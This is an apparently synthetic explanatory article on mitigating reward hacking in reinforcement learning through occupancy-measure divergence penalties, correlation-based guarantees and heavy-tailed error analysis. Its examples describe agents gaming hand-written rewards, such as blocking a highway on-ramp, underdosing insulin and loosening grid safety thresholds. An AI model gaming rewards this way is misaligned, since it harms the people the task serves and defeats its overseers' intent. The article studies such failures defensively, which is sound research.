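# Penalizing departure from typical states when optimizing a hand-written reward

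## Hand-written rewards and the situations their designers had in mind

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more of it. In many applications, a person writes the reward by hand as a short formula over things that are easy to measure. The formula usually works in the situations its author had in mind. In other situations it may have little to do with what the author wanted, and ordinary training does not keep the agent out of them. One family of remedies subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent spends time in situations that are rare in a trusted record of behavior.

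*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated highway merge in which most cars follow a fixed model of human driving and a learned controller drives the rest. The controller reads the position and speed of its own car and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and sets its car's acceleration. The designer wanted short journeys for everyone but rewarded the average speed of all the cars, which sounds like the same goal. Small neural networks trained on this reward learned to merge from the on-ramp, slowing the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there. The highway cars then never brake for a merging car, and because they greatly outnumber the cars on the ramp, average speed goes up. Average commute time also goes up, because the people on the ramp are stuck.

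A *state* is the situation at one moment (here the positions and speeds of the cars), an *action* is what the agent does in it (an acceleration), and a *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. The agent trains on the *proxy reward*, here average speed. The *true reward* is what the designer wants, here low commute time, and the agent never observes it. Defining *reward hacking* requires a threshold, because a mediocre policy is not obviously hacking anything. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases the threshold on a *reference policy*, a trusted way of behaving that is already available (called the base policy in the paper). Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy reward yields less true reward than the reference policy achieves, so that the designer would have done better to skip the training and use the reference policy.

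### Why the formula looked right

Average speed was not a careless choice. *Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination from Pixels* (2023) gives the controlled cars in a merge environment the goal of damping stop-and-go waves and raising average speed. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) prints a typical formula for a freeway-exit controller:

$$r(t) = \|v_{\text{des}}\| - \|v_{\text{des}} - v(t)\| - \alpha \sum_i \max[h_{\max} - h_i(t),\, 0]$$

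Here $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed of the traffic and $v(t)$ is its actual speed. The last term penalizes each controlled car whose gap to the car in front, $h_i$, falls below $h_{\max}$, because tailgating sets off traffic waves. The formula seems reasonable, but a car stopped on an empty ramp incurs no tailgating penalty and reduces the speed term only by its own share.

Laidlaw and colleagues seem right that designers imagine a distribution of behavior and write a reward that captures the objective under it. When people drive in the usual way, fast traffic and short commutes go together, and Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between the two rewards in simulated human driving. Pan and colleagues measured the same kind of correlation on the driving of their own networks and found that it was negative for the speed-for-commute proxy, the only proxy they tested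 for which it was. The two results are compatible because a correlation between two rewards depends on whose behavior supplies the states, and human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp.

A designer who anticipates the blocked ramp can penalize it in the reward. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a controller for the flow of cars from a ramp onto a highway. Its reward adds up speeds in three zones, then subtracts a term for the length of the ramp queue and a heavily weighted term that applies once the queue passes 90% of the ramp's capacity. The heavy penalty discourages overflow but does not rule it out.

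Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, grant that a designer can typically patch any single failure of a reward formula after identifying it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. Having a language model write the formula does not remove the difficulty either. When Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, gave a model an extremely detailed description of the intended reward, the formula it wrote was often no better aligned than one written with no description.

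Not every short formula fails. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies across traffic, epidemic control, insulin dosing and a video game, and training on four of them did not lower the true reward. But the designer does not know beforehand whether a particular formula will fail.

### The remedy in general form

A penalty on unfamiliar states needs no list of failures. It needs a measure of where a policy spends its time, and the standard one is the *occupancy measure*. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the relative frequency of visits to each state and action, discounted by how far in the future they lie. In symbols, for a policy $\pi$,

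$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below one. Laidlaw and colleagues set it to 0.99 in the traffic environment, so a visit 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as a visit now. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. Summing over actions gives a state-only version, which is the share of discounted time the agent spends in each state, whatever it does there.

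The *return* of a policy is its discounted total reward, scaled by the same factor, and it equals the average reward over the occupancy measure:

$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

The identity is simple and does a lot of work. A policy can raise its proxy return only by shifting time from some states and actions to others, so reward hacking amounts to shifting time to places where the proxy reward is high and the true reward is low. The remedy charges for the shift. Training maximizes

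$$J(\pi, R_{\text{proxy}}) - \lambda\, D(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})$$

where $D$ is a divergence, a number that is zero when the two occupancy measures coincide and grows as they separate, and the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight against the proxy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues use the square root of one such divergence, because that form comes with a guarantee for proxies that correlate with the true reward on familiar states.

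$\mu_{\text{ref}}$ can come from human demonstrations, logs of a system already in use, or a trusted policy. For traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues generated data from a standard model of human driving and trained a network to imitate the data. For insulin dosing, they imitated a conventional feedback controller. For epidemic control, they imitated a mixture of hand-written lockdown rules and strategies that governments had used. Pan and colleagues, who wanted to detect bad policies rather than prevent them, used a small network whose true reward was acceptable but not the best available. A reference doesn't have to be excellent, as long as it spends its time in situations where the hand-written reward is sound.

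### Measuring departure on three states

An invented example illustrates the divergences. Suppose the merge is always in one of three states (free flow, slow merging or blocked ramp), with the following speeds and commute times.

| State | Average speed (m/s) | Average commute (min) | Reference policy's share of time | Blocking policy's share of time | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free flow | 25 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.56 |
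| Slow merging | 15 | 14 | 9% | 5% | 0.56 |
| Blocked ramp | 28 | 30 | 1% | 45% | 45 |

Averaged over the shares, the reference policy gets a speed of 24.13 and a commute of 10.6 minutes, while the blocking policy gets a speed of 25.85 and a commute of 19.2 minutes. The blocking policy raises the proxy reward by 7% but nearly doubles the commute.

The last column gives the *density ratio*, which is the blocking policy's share of time in a state divided by the reference policy's share. All the usual penalties are based on this ratio.

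The *KL divergence* averages the logarithm of the ratio, weighted by the trained policy's shares: 0.5 × ln 0.56 + 0.05 × ln 0.56 + 0.45 × ln 45, or about 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself with the same weights and subtracts one, which gives about 19.6. The blocked ramp accounts for nearly all of both figures. A third approach sets a *cap* on the ratio and forbids any policy that exceeds it anywhere. The largest ratio here is 45, so a cap of 10 would rule out this policy and any other that keeps the ramp blocked more than 10% of the time.

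These measures differ in how much they change when a state is rarer under the reference policy. If the reference policy blocked the ramp 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, with the difference going to free flow, the largest ratio would become 450 and chi-squared would rise to about 202, while KL would rise only from 1.39 to about 2.4.

If the reference policy never blocks the ramp, the ratio there has a zero in the denominator, and both divergences are infinite for any policy that does block it. Such a state lies outside the reference policy's *support*, the set of states and actions it reaches. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) explains why the region outside the support is the dangerous one. Agreement between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy constrains the true reward only within that support. Outside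 it, the true reward can be arbitrarily low without contradicting anything the designer has checked.

A third policy merges more smoothly and spends 95% of its time in free flow, 4% in slow merging and 1% with the ramp blocked. Its average speed is 24.63 and its commute 10.4 minutes, both a little better than the reference, and its chi-squared divergence from the reference is only 0.03. With a chi-squared penalty and $\lambda = 0.1$, the smooth policy scores 24.63, the reference 24.13 and the blocking policy 23.89, which is the order the designer would want. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the penalty is too weak, and the blocking policy scores highest at 25.65. At $\lambda = 20$ the penalty for even the smooth policy's small departure exceeds its gain in reward, so the reference scores highest.

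### Why the penalty falls on states

It would be easier to penalize the agent for acting differently from the reference policy in each state it reaches, but small differences in actions can lead to large differences in states. This happens in the glucose simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues used, where a policy doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward puts weight on the cost of insulin, while the true reward measures the patient's health risk. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin at each dose than the reference would. Because it doses every five minutes, or 288 times a day, the shortfalls add up until the patient's typical glucose level is far outside the healthy range. The policy is then in states the reference rarely reaches, but its actions still resemble what the reference would do there. A penalty on actions therefore stays small, whereas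 a penalty on occupancy takes the change in glucose levels into account.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the problem is general. For any standard divergence between action distributions, however the designer scales it, the penalty fails in some environment of the following kind. In one state, the reference policy has a small chance per step of moving to a second state and staying there for good, and the altered policy doubles that chance. With $\gamma = 0.99$, raising the chance from 1% to 2% produces a difference of only about 0.004 nats between the two action distributions, but it raises the second state's share of the time from a half to about two thirds. If the proxy reward is higher in the second state and the true reward is higher in the first, the altered policy earns more proxy reward, incurs almost no penalty and loses true reward.

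The detectors that Pan and colleagues tried on the on-ramp policies give similar evidence. They compared a suspect policy's actions with a trusted policy's at intervals along a drive. When the differences were averaged over the drive, the detectors rated a bad policy as more suspect than an acceptable one 53% to 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using the range of the differences instead of their average raised this to 71%. The test covered only 23 policies, so the exact figures deserve little weight. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained with an action penalty in traffic, it did nearly as well as the occupancy penalty. Comparing actions can therefore work, but it is a less direct measure of where the agent ends up, which is what the designer is worried about.

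### What a penalty on states has to achieve

The situations the reference usually visits are only a stand-in for those the designer had in mind. Logs can include situations where the formula is already wrong, as the invented reference's do for 1% of its time, and they can omit situations where the formula would have worked well. A program also has to estimate the density ratio from samples, and a policy in training may find places where the estimate is off. The penalty, as computed in practice, may therefore not keep the policy where the formula is right.

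The penalty also discourages good rare states, because the divergence doesn't depend on whether a state is good or bad. If the third state in the table were "cars from the two lanes take turns without braking", the blocking policy would be desirable, but its chi-squared penalty would still be 19.6. Marklund and colleagues count staying close to a base policy among the workable protections against a bad objective, but add that it limits the value the system can produce. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested in small gridworlds whether any positive $\lambda$ would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both the cautious starting policy and the hacking one. In many of the runs, no such $\lambda$ existed.

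## What the penalty guarantees when the reward is right on familiar states

A penalty on unfamiliar states can protect the designer only if the hand-written reward gets something right in familiar ones. Proving anything requires a more precise version of this condition, and researchers have proposed two. One treats the hand-written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, but only in the environment where the designer tested it. The other assumes that the hand-written reward and the true reward are correlated, to a known degree, over the states a reference policy visits, and it leads to a provable guarantee.

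### A formula as evidence about one environment

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer expects it to encounter grass and dirt paths. She writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, tests it on maps with those terrains, and finds nothing wrong. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward does not penalize because she never thought of it. A reward that did penalize lava would have produced the same behavior on her lava-free maps, so her reward is not evidence that she considers lava harmless.

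To turn this into a calculation, they assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells on a path. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights that express what she wants, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature counts of an agent that optimizes $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$. The designer is more likely to write a formula if it leads to behavior she likes in that environment:

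$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big)$$

The number $\beta$ expresses how good she is at writing rewards. At zero she picks a formula at random. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate $w$ for the true weights:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

where $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the formulas she could have written.

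No path in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava count is zero in $\tilde\phi$ and in every term of $\tilde Z$. The lava weight therefore does not affect the fraction. If the prior treats the weights as independent, seeing the formula does not change the agent's beliefs about lava. The grass weight did affect behavior on the training maps, so the formula is informative about grass.

Computing $\tilde Z$ exactly requires solving a planning problem for every formula the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one approximation, they run the agent on the written formula in the training environment, treat the resulting behavior as if the designer had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and infer a reward from those demonstrations. The inference uses only the behavior the formula produced in the training environment, not the formula itself.

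Uncertainty about lava doesn't help an agent that maximizes expected reward, because that agent behaves as if the average weight were the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample weights from the posterior and choose the path that does best under the least favorable weights in the sample. This planner needs a baseline because shifting all the features by a constant can change which path looks safest. The baseline that worked best was the average feature counts from the training environment. With it, an uncertain agent falls back on paths like those it took in training, and a penalty toward a reference policy encourages similar behavior.

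The test environment was Lavaland, a grid of cells with several terrain types. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. The measure was the share of test runs in which the robot entered lava. In one version, the robot had a feature for lava that had always been zero in training. In another, it had two sensors that agreed on every training map, but on test maps one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took the hand-written reward literally could enter the lava in both versions, while the cautious robot reliably avoided it.

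In two harder versions, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers per cell whose distribution depended on the terrain. When the designer's reward was a linear function of those numbers, fitted to 1,000 samples of familiar terrain, the results were about as good as in the easy versions. When the designer first trained a classifier to recognize dirt, grass and target, then based the reward on its output, every method did much worse. The classifier could only label lava as one of those three classes, and it sometimes labeled it as target.

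Lavaland is a small grid with linear rewards, and the method works only if the prior gives some weight to a reward close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a cautious robot would avoid good surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold, as well as lava.

Caution also reveals little about preferences that the training environment never brought out. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking agent. Its user would pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she forgets to say so because the agent never wrongly picks one in training. Her formula shows which of the training flights is best, but not how she ranks the others. Mindermann and colleagues therefore have the agent ask her to choose from small sets of reward formulas that lead to different second-best flights. With simulated users, small sets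 led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Questions about one training environment still can't cover features that appear only later. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) has the agent ask about batches of newly encountered environments and plan cautiously until it has the answers.

### Correlation on the states the reference visits

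Inverse reward design needs a prior over true rewards and a great deal of planning. Laidlaw and colleagues assume less about the designer and ask for a single number. First put the two rewards on a common scale by subtracting each one's average under the reference policy and dividing by its standard deviation there:

$$\tilde Z = \frac{R_{\text{proxy}} - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R_{\text{proxy}})}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}, \qquad Z = \frac{R_{\text{true}} - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R_{\text{true}})}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}$$

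$\tilde Z$ and $Z$ are the proxy and true rewards, standardized to have mean zero and variance one under the reference policy. The proxy is *r-correlated* with the true reward if the average of $\tilde Z Z$ over the reference policy's occupancy measure is $r$ and $r > 0$.

The definition rules out proxies that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also lets the proxy and the true reward differ by any amount in states the reference rarely or never visits. Earlier definitions were stricter. One counted a proxy as unhackable only if it equaled the true reward up to scaling, and another required the two rewards to stay within a fixed distance of each other in every state. Blocking the on-ramp violates the second requirement because the stuck cars' commutes can become arbitrarily long.

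Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators, in the training of a chatbot, and in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes look watered from there. In all five settings, the proxy and true rewards correlated positively under the reference policy. When a policy was trained on the proxy alone, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below the reference policy's.

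The invented highway merge from the previous section also fits the definition. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of commute time. Their standard deviations are 2.89 m/s and 2.26 minutes, and their correlation $r$ is about 0.38. The correlation would be perfect if the reference policy encountered only free flow and slow merging, but the policy also spends 1% of its time with the ramp blocked, when traffic is fastest and commutes are longest.

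### From correlation to a guarantee

Suppose a new policy $\pi$ raises the proxy reward. Let its *proxy gain* $g$ be the rise in proxy return over the reference policy, divided by $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$, and let its *true gain* $t$ be the corresponding rise in true return, scaled the same way. The designer can measure $g$ and wants to know how low $t$ could be.

Start by splitting the normalized proxy into a part that tracks the true reward and a remainder:

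$$\tilde Z = r Z + W$$

Under the reference policy, the remainder $W$ has mean zero and is uncorrelated with $Z$. Its variance is $1 + r^2 - 2r \cdot r = 1 - r^2$, so a proxy with a high correlation has a small remainder.

Now average both sides over the new policy's occupancy measure. The average of $\tilde Z$ is $g$ and the average of $Z$ is $t$, so

$$g = r\,t + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[W], \qquad\text{or}\qquad t = \frac{g - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[W]}{r}$$

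The risk comes entirely from the remainder. If the policy reaches states where $W$ is large, some or all of its proxy gain comes from those states, and the true gain may be negative.

The remainder averages zero under the reference policy, so its average under the new policy depends only on how the policy has shifted its time. With $L = \mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ for the density ratio,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[W] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[(L-1)\,W\big]$$

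The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of $W$ is $1 - r^2$, and the average square of $L - 1$ under the reference is the chi-squared divergence. The remainder can therefore contribute at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$, which gives the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues:

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}\Big)$$

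The theorem is also why Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the square root of the divergence. Multiplying the bracket by $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ and dropping a constant gives $J(\pi, R_{\text{proxy}}) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with $\lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The reference policy has no gain and no divergence, so its bound is zero. Any policy that scores at least as well as the reference on this penalized objective therefore has at least as much true reward, so it is not reward hacking by their definition.

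When the reward is right on familiar states, the penalty guarantees that the trained policy performs at least as well as the reference policy. If the reference is close to the best possible policy, the trained policy will be too, but if the reference is poor, the trained policy may also be poor.

In the merge example, the formula gives $\lambda \approx 2.66$. With this value, the smooth policy, which spends 95% of its time in free flow, scores 24.16. The reference scores 24.13 and the blocking policy about 14.1. The margin between the first two is small, but the order is right. The formula computes $\lambda$ from $r$ and the spread of speeds, so no trial and error is needed.

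### The exact worst case

Cauchy-Schwarz limits what the remainder could contribute, but it ignores the proxy gain, which the designer has already measured. That measurement restricts how the policy can have shifted its time. Liu and colleagues use this restriction to find the exact worst case for the policy among all true rewards that have correlation $r$ with the proxy and a given mean and variance under the reference policy. The reasoning resembles the cautious planning of inverse reward design, except that the candidate rewards come from a correlation and not from a posterior.

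Their proof uses Lagrange multipliers, but splitting the rewards the other way around gives the same answer. Write the true reward as $Z = r\tilde Z + V$, where $V$ has variance $1-r^2$ and is uncorrelated with the proxy. Then $t = r g + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[(L-1)V]$. The shift in time $L - 1$ also splits into two parts. One is $g\tilde Z$, the part that follows the proxy, and it contributes nothing to the average because $V$ is uncorrelated with $\tilde Z$. What is left of the shift has average square $\chi^2 - g^2$. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz to that part alone gives

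$$t \;\ge\; r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

This bound is exact, because some reward in the set attains it. The set isn't convex, since all its rewards must have the same variance, so an optimizer could in principle stop at one that is only locally worst. Liu and colleagues show that this can't happen, because once the mean and correlation are fixed, the remaining rewards form a sphere, and a linear function on a sphere has no stationary points except its maximum and minimum.

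Apart from a term in the proxy, the least favorable reward falls linearly as the density ratio rises, so the states with the lowest reward are those the policy visits much more often than the reference did. Suppose $r = 0.6$, $g = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 4$, and the policy visits a state with average proxy reward ten times as often as the reference did. If the true reward is the least favorable one, its value at that state is 4.2 standard deviations below average.

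The table compares the two bounds for a policy with $r = 0.6$ and a proxy gain of one standard deviation. The divergence $\chi^2$ is at least 1 here because it is always at least $g^2$.

| Chi-squared divergence | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Exact worst case of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| 1.44 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| 1.5625 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.79 |

The two bounds cross zero at the same point, and this is true in general. The first is positive when $g > \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. For a positive $g$, the second is positive when $r^2 g^2 > (1-r^2)(\chi^2 - g^2)$, which simplifies to $g^2 > (1-r^2)\chi^2$. Both come down to

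$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{\chi^2}} > \sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The two methods therefore guarantee improvement over the reference for the same policies, and near the break-even point they guarantee almost the same amount. Further away, the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is looser. At $r = 0.6$ or below, for a policy whose shift follows the proxy perfectly, it guarantees only a little over half the gain that the exact bound does.

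### Which policies pass

The left-hand side of the condition is the correlation, under the reference policy, between the density ratio and the proxy reward. It is high when the policy has shifted its time toward states roughly in proportion to their proxy reward. The true gain is likewise $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the correlation between the density ratio and the true reward. The density ratio may not correlate with the true reward, even if both correlate with the proxy reward. A positive correlation between them is certain only when the squares of their correlations with the proxy reward add up to more than one.

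This is a demanding test when $r$ is modest:

| $r$ | Lowest passing correlation between density ratio and proxy | Largest passing $\chi^2$ at a proxy gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 50 |

At $r = 0.3$, the policy must follow the proxy almost exactly across the familiar states, and hardly any of its shift can go elsewhere. Reward hacking usually falls far short of this requirement because it tends to concentrate on a few rare states.

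In the merge example the threshold is 0.92. The smooth policy passes because its density ratio has a correlation of 0.99 with speed. The exact bound guarantees that this policy shortens the average commute by at least 0.10 minutes, and the actual saving is 0.20. The blocking policy's correlation is only 0.13. In its worst case the average commute lengthens by 8.6 minutes, which is what actually happens. The worst case matches the outcome because, with three states, only two true rewards have the required mean, variance and correlation with speed: the actual one and one that would make a blocked ramp highly desirable. The designer can't tell from her measurements of speed which of the two is the true reward, so the bound has to cover both.

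The same ambiguity means that a good policy can fail to get a positive bound. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any $r$ between zero and one, there is an environment where some policy improves both rewards without leaving the reference policy's support, but no policy has a bound above zero. At $r = 0.5$, their construction reduces to three outcomes that are equally likely under the reference policy. The true rewards are 1, −1 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The agent can replace the second outcome with the first but cannot affect the third.

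Always choosing the first outcome over the second raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations and the proxy by 0.41. However, the density ratio's correlation with the proxy is 0.5, below the threshold of 0.87. Another designer, whose true rewards were 0, 1 and −1, would have the same proxy with the same correlation to her true reward, but this policy would lower her true reward by 0.41 standard deviations. The penalty retains the reference policy in both cases, which prevents the second designer's loss but also blocks the first designer's improvement.

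Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any $r$, however low, there is some environment where the bound can be positive and where maximizing it gives the best policy under the true reward. (The example in their proof uses half the correct chi-squared divergence and works only for $r$ above 0.5, but the result itself holds.) Suppose the agent picks one of two actions, with proxy rewards of 1 and −1, and the reference policy picks each half the time. The true rewards are 0.2 and −0.2 respectively, plus a large random amount that the agent can't affect, which brings $r$ down to 0.2. For always taking the better action, the looser bound guarantees a true gain of 0.10 and the exact one guarantees 0.20, which is the actual gain. The low correlation does no harm here because it is due entirely to the random amount.

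It is hard to tell in advance whether a realistic environment is more like the first example or the second. Laidlaw and colleagues rely on their experiments, in which true reward often rose. That is good evidence that the penalty is useful, but it doesn't show that the bound was positive, since true reward can rise even when the bound isn't positive.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over to actions

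Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on action distributions can fail even when the hand-written reward is correlated with the true one. They take the two-state environments from the previous section, where the two rewards are exact opposites, and add two states where the rewards agree completely. The agent can't change the share of time it spends in the added states, which is 80% when the correlation is $r = 0.6$.

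With a discount factor of 0.99, the altered policy, which leaves the high-true-reward state sooner, gains 0.066 standard deviations of proxy reward and loses the same amount of true reward. The KL penalty on its actions is about 0.00026 before scaling by the penalty coefficient, so the coefficient would have to exceed 250 to outweigh the gain. Choosing a larger coefficient beforehand does not solve the problem, because a discount factor closer to one shrinks the penalty further and barely changes the gain.

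The penalty on states works in this case, because it leaves the reference policy with the higher score. The root chi-squared divergence between the two policies' state occupancies is about 0.15, and the theorem's $\lambda$ is 0.8, so the penalty is about 0.12, nearly twice the gain.

The two kinds of penalty are the same when the agent makes only one decision per episode, since its actions then can't affect which states it encounters. Developers usually model chatbot training this way, treating a whole response as one action.

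### What the designer has to take on trust

The guarantee requires a value for $r$, which depends on the true reward, and the agent never observes that reward. Laidlaw et al. and Liu et al. both leave the designer to choose $r$ as part of tuning the penalty. If the chosen value is too high, a policy that appears guaranteed to increase the true reward can reduce it. For example, the policy in the first table with a divergence of 1.44 has a guaranteed gain of 0.069 if $r$ is 0.6, but its true reward could fall by 0.07 if $r$ is 0.5.

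Both rewards must also have finite variance under the reference policy, or their correlation is undefined. Heavy-tailed reward errors can violate this condition. The divergence needs to be accurate too, but in practice it is an estimate from samples.

The most fragile assumption is that the trained policy never leaves the reference policy's support. If it does, neither bound guarantees anything. In the merge example, $r$ is 0.38 when the reference policy blocks the ramp 1% of the time. If it blocks the ramp 0.1% of the time, with the difference going to free flow, $r$ rises to 0.86, because the state where speed is misleading has little weight in the average. If it never blocks the ramp, $r$ is 1 and the theorem's coefficient $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is zero. A designer who followed the theorem would then apply no penalty, and only the assumption about support would rule out blocking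 the ramp.

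## Heavy-tailed reward errors and the choice of divergence

The guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues applies only when the proxy and true rewards have finite variance under the reference policy. A hand-written reward can violate this condition if it occasionally takes enormous values for reasons unrelated to what the designer wants. Suppose a simulated robot earns reward for speed. Very rarely, its foot sinks into the floor, and the physics engine corrects the overlap by throwing the robot across the map at a thousand times walking speed. Whether a penalty can stop the agent from exploiting such accidents depends on which divergence it uses and how quickly the accidents become rarer as the reward from them grows.

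### Light and heavy tails

Write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error $X$, and consider how often the error exceeds a level $x$ under the reference policy. The error is *light-tailed* if this probability falls at least as fast as some exponential. It is *heavy-tailed* if the probability falls more slowly than every exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{sx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad\text{for all } s > 0$$

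Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while lognormal and power-law distributions are heavy-tailed. If the reward error $X$ satisfies $P(X > x) = e^{-x}$, it exceeds 20 about twice in a billion steps. If $P(X > x) = x^{-3}$, it exceeds 20 about once in 8,000 steps and exceeds 1,000 about once in a billion.

A simulator with finitely many states has a largest possible reward, so its reward can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

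### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL

The first theorem of Kwa and colleagues concerns a KL penalty. Pick a threshold $t$ and let a new policy spend a fraction $c/t$ of its time in states where the error exceeds $t$. Those states contribute at least $c/t \times t = c$ to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is roughly the fraction of time moved multiplied by the logarithm of the density ratio, so it is at most about

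$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{P(X>t)}$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so raising the threshold shrinks the KL toward zero but leaves the gain at $c$. Since $c$ can be any number, a policy can achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL.

Theorem 2 covers light tails, where a small KL allows only a small change in the average. If the true reward is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, the two theorems together show that a policy can have unlimited proxy reward but no more true reward than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It doesn't meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, because the true reward doesn't fall below the reference policy's. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog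 version of the work, adds that the true reward could fall without limit if it is heavy-tailed too. It also notes that such a policy is hard to detect by watching it, because it behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time.

Theorem 3 extends the result from distributions of numbers to policies. It assumes that actions have deterministic effects and that the return depends only on the final state, as when a language model writes a response and receives one score for it. The proof multiplies the probability of each trajectory by a factor that depends only on its return, then derives a policy that produces trajectories with these new probabilities.

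Penalizing states instead of actions does not solve this problem. Kwa and colleagues remark that the weakness comes from KL itself, so it also affects KL on state occupancy. The proxy return is an average over the occupancy measure, and Theorem 1 applies to averages over any distribution. For the problem to occur, the agent must be able to reach the extreme states, but it only has to visit them rarely.

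### A power law worked through

Suppose the error is at least 1 and exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-a}$. Its mean is $a/(a-1)$, and its mean among states where it exceeds a threshold $t$ is $ta/(a-1)$. A policy follows the reference for a fraction $1-e$ of its time and spends the rest in states with error above $t$, visiting them in the same proportions as the reference does. The table uses the value of $e$ that raises the average proxy reward by exactly 1, and the whole increase is error.

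| Threshold $t$ | KL, $a=3$ | Chi-squared, $a=3$ | KL, $a=1.5$ | Chi-squared, $a=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 5.5 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 445 | 0.0006 | 0.0035 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 444,000 | 0.000002 | 0.0001 |

With $a = 3$ and $t = 1{,}000$, the policy moves about one step in 1,500 to states that the reference reaches once in a billion steps, so the density ratio there is about 670,000. KL depends on the logarithm of this ratio, which is about 13, so KL is only 0.008 nats, while chi-squared is 445.

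For $a = 1.5$, chi-squared fails as well. The policy needs to spend only one step in three million above a threshold of a million. The density ratio there is about 330, which is too small to offset how rarely the policy goes there. The chi-squared divergence in this example is proportional to $t^{a-2}$, so as the threshold rises, it grows if $a$ is above 2 and vanishes if $a$ is below 2. The variance of the error also becomes infinite at $a = 2$. The KL vanishes for every $a$ above 1.

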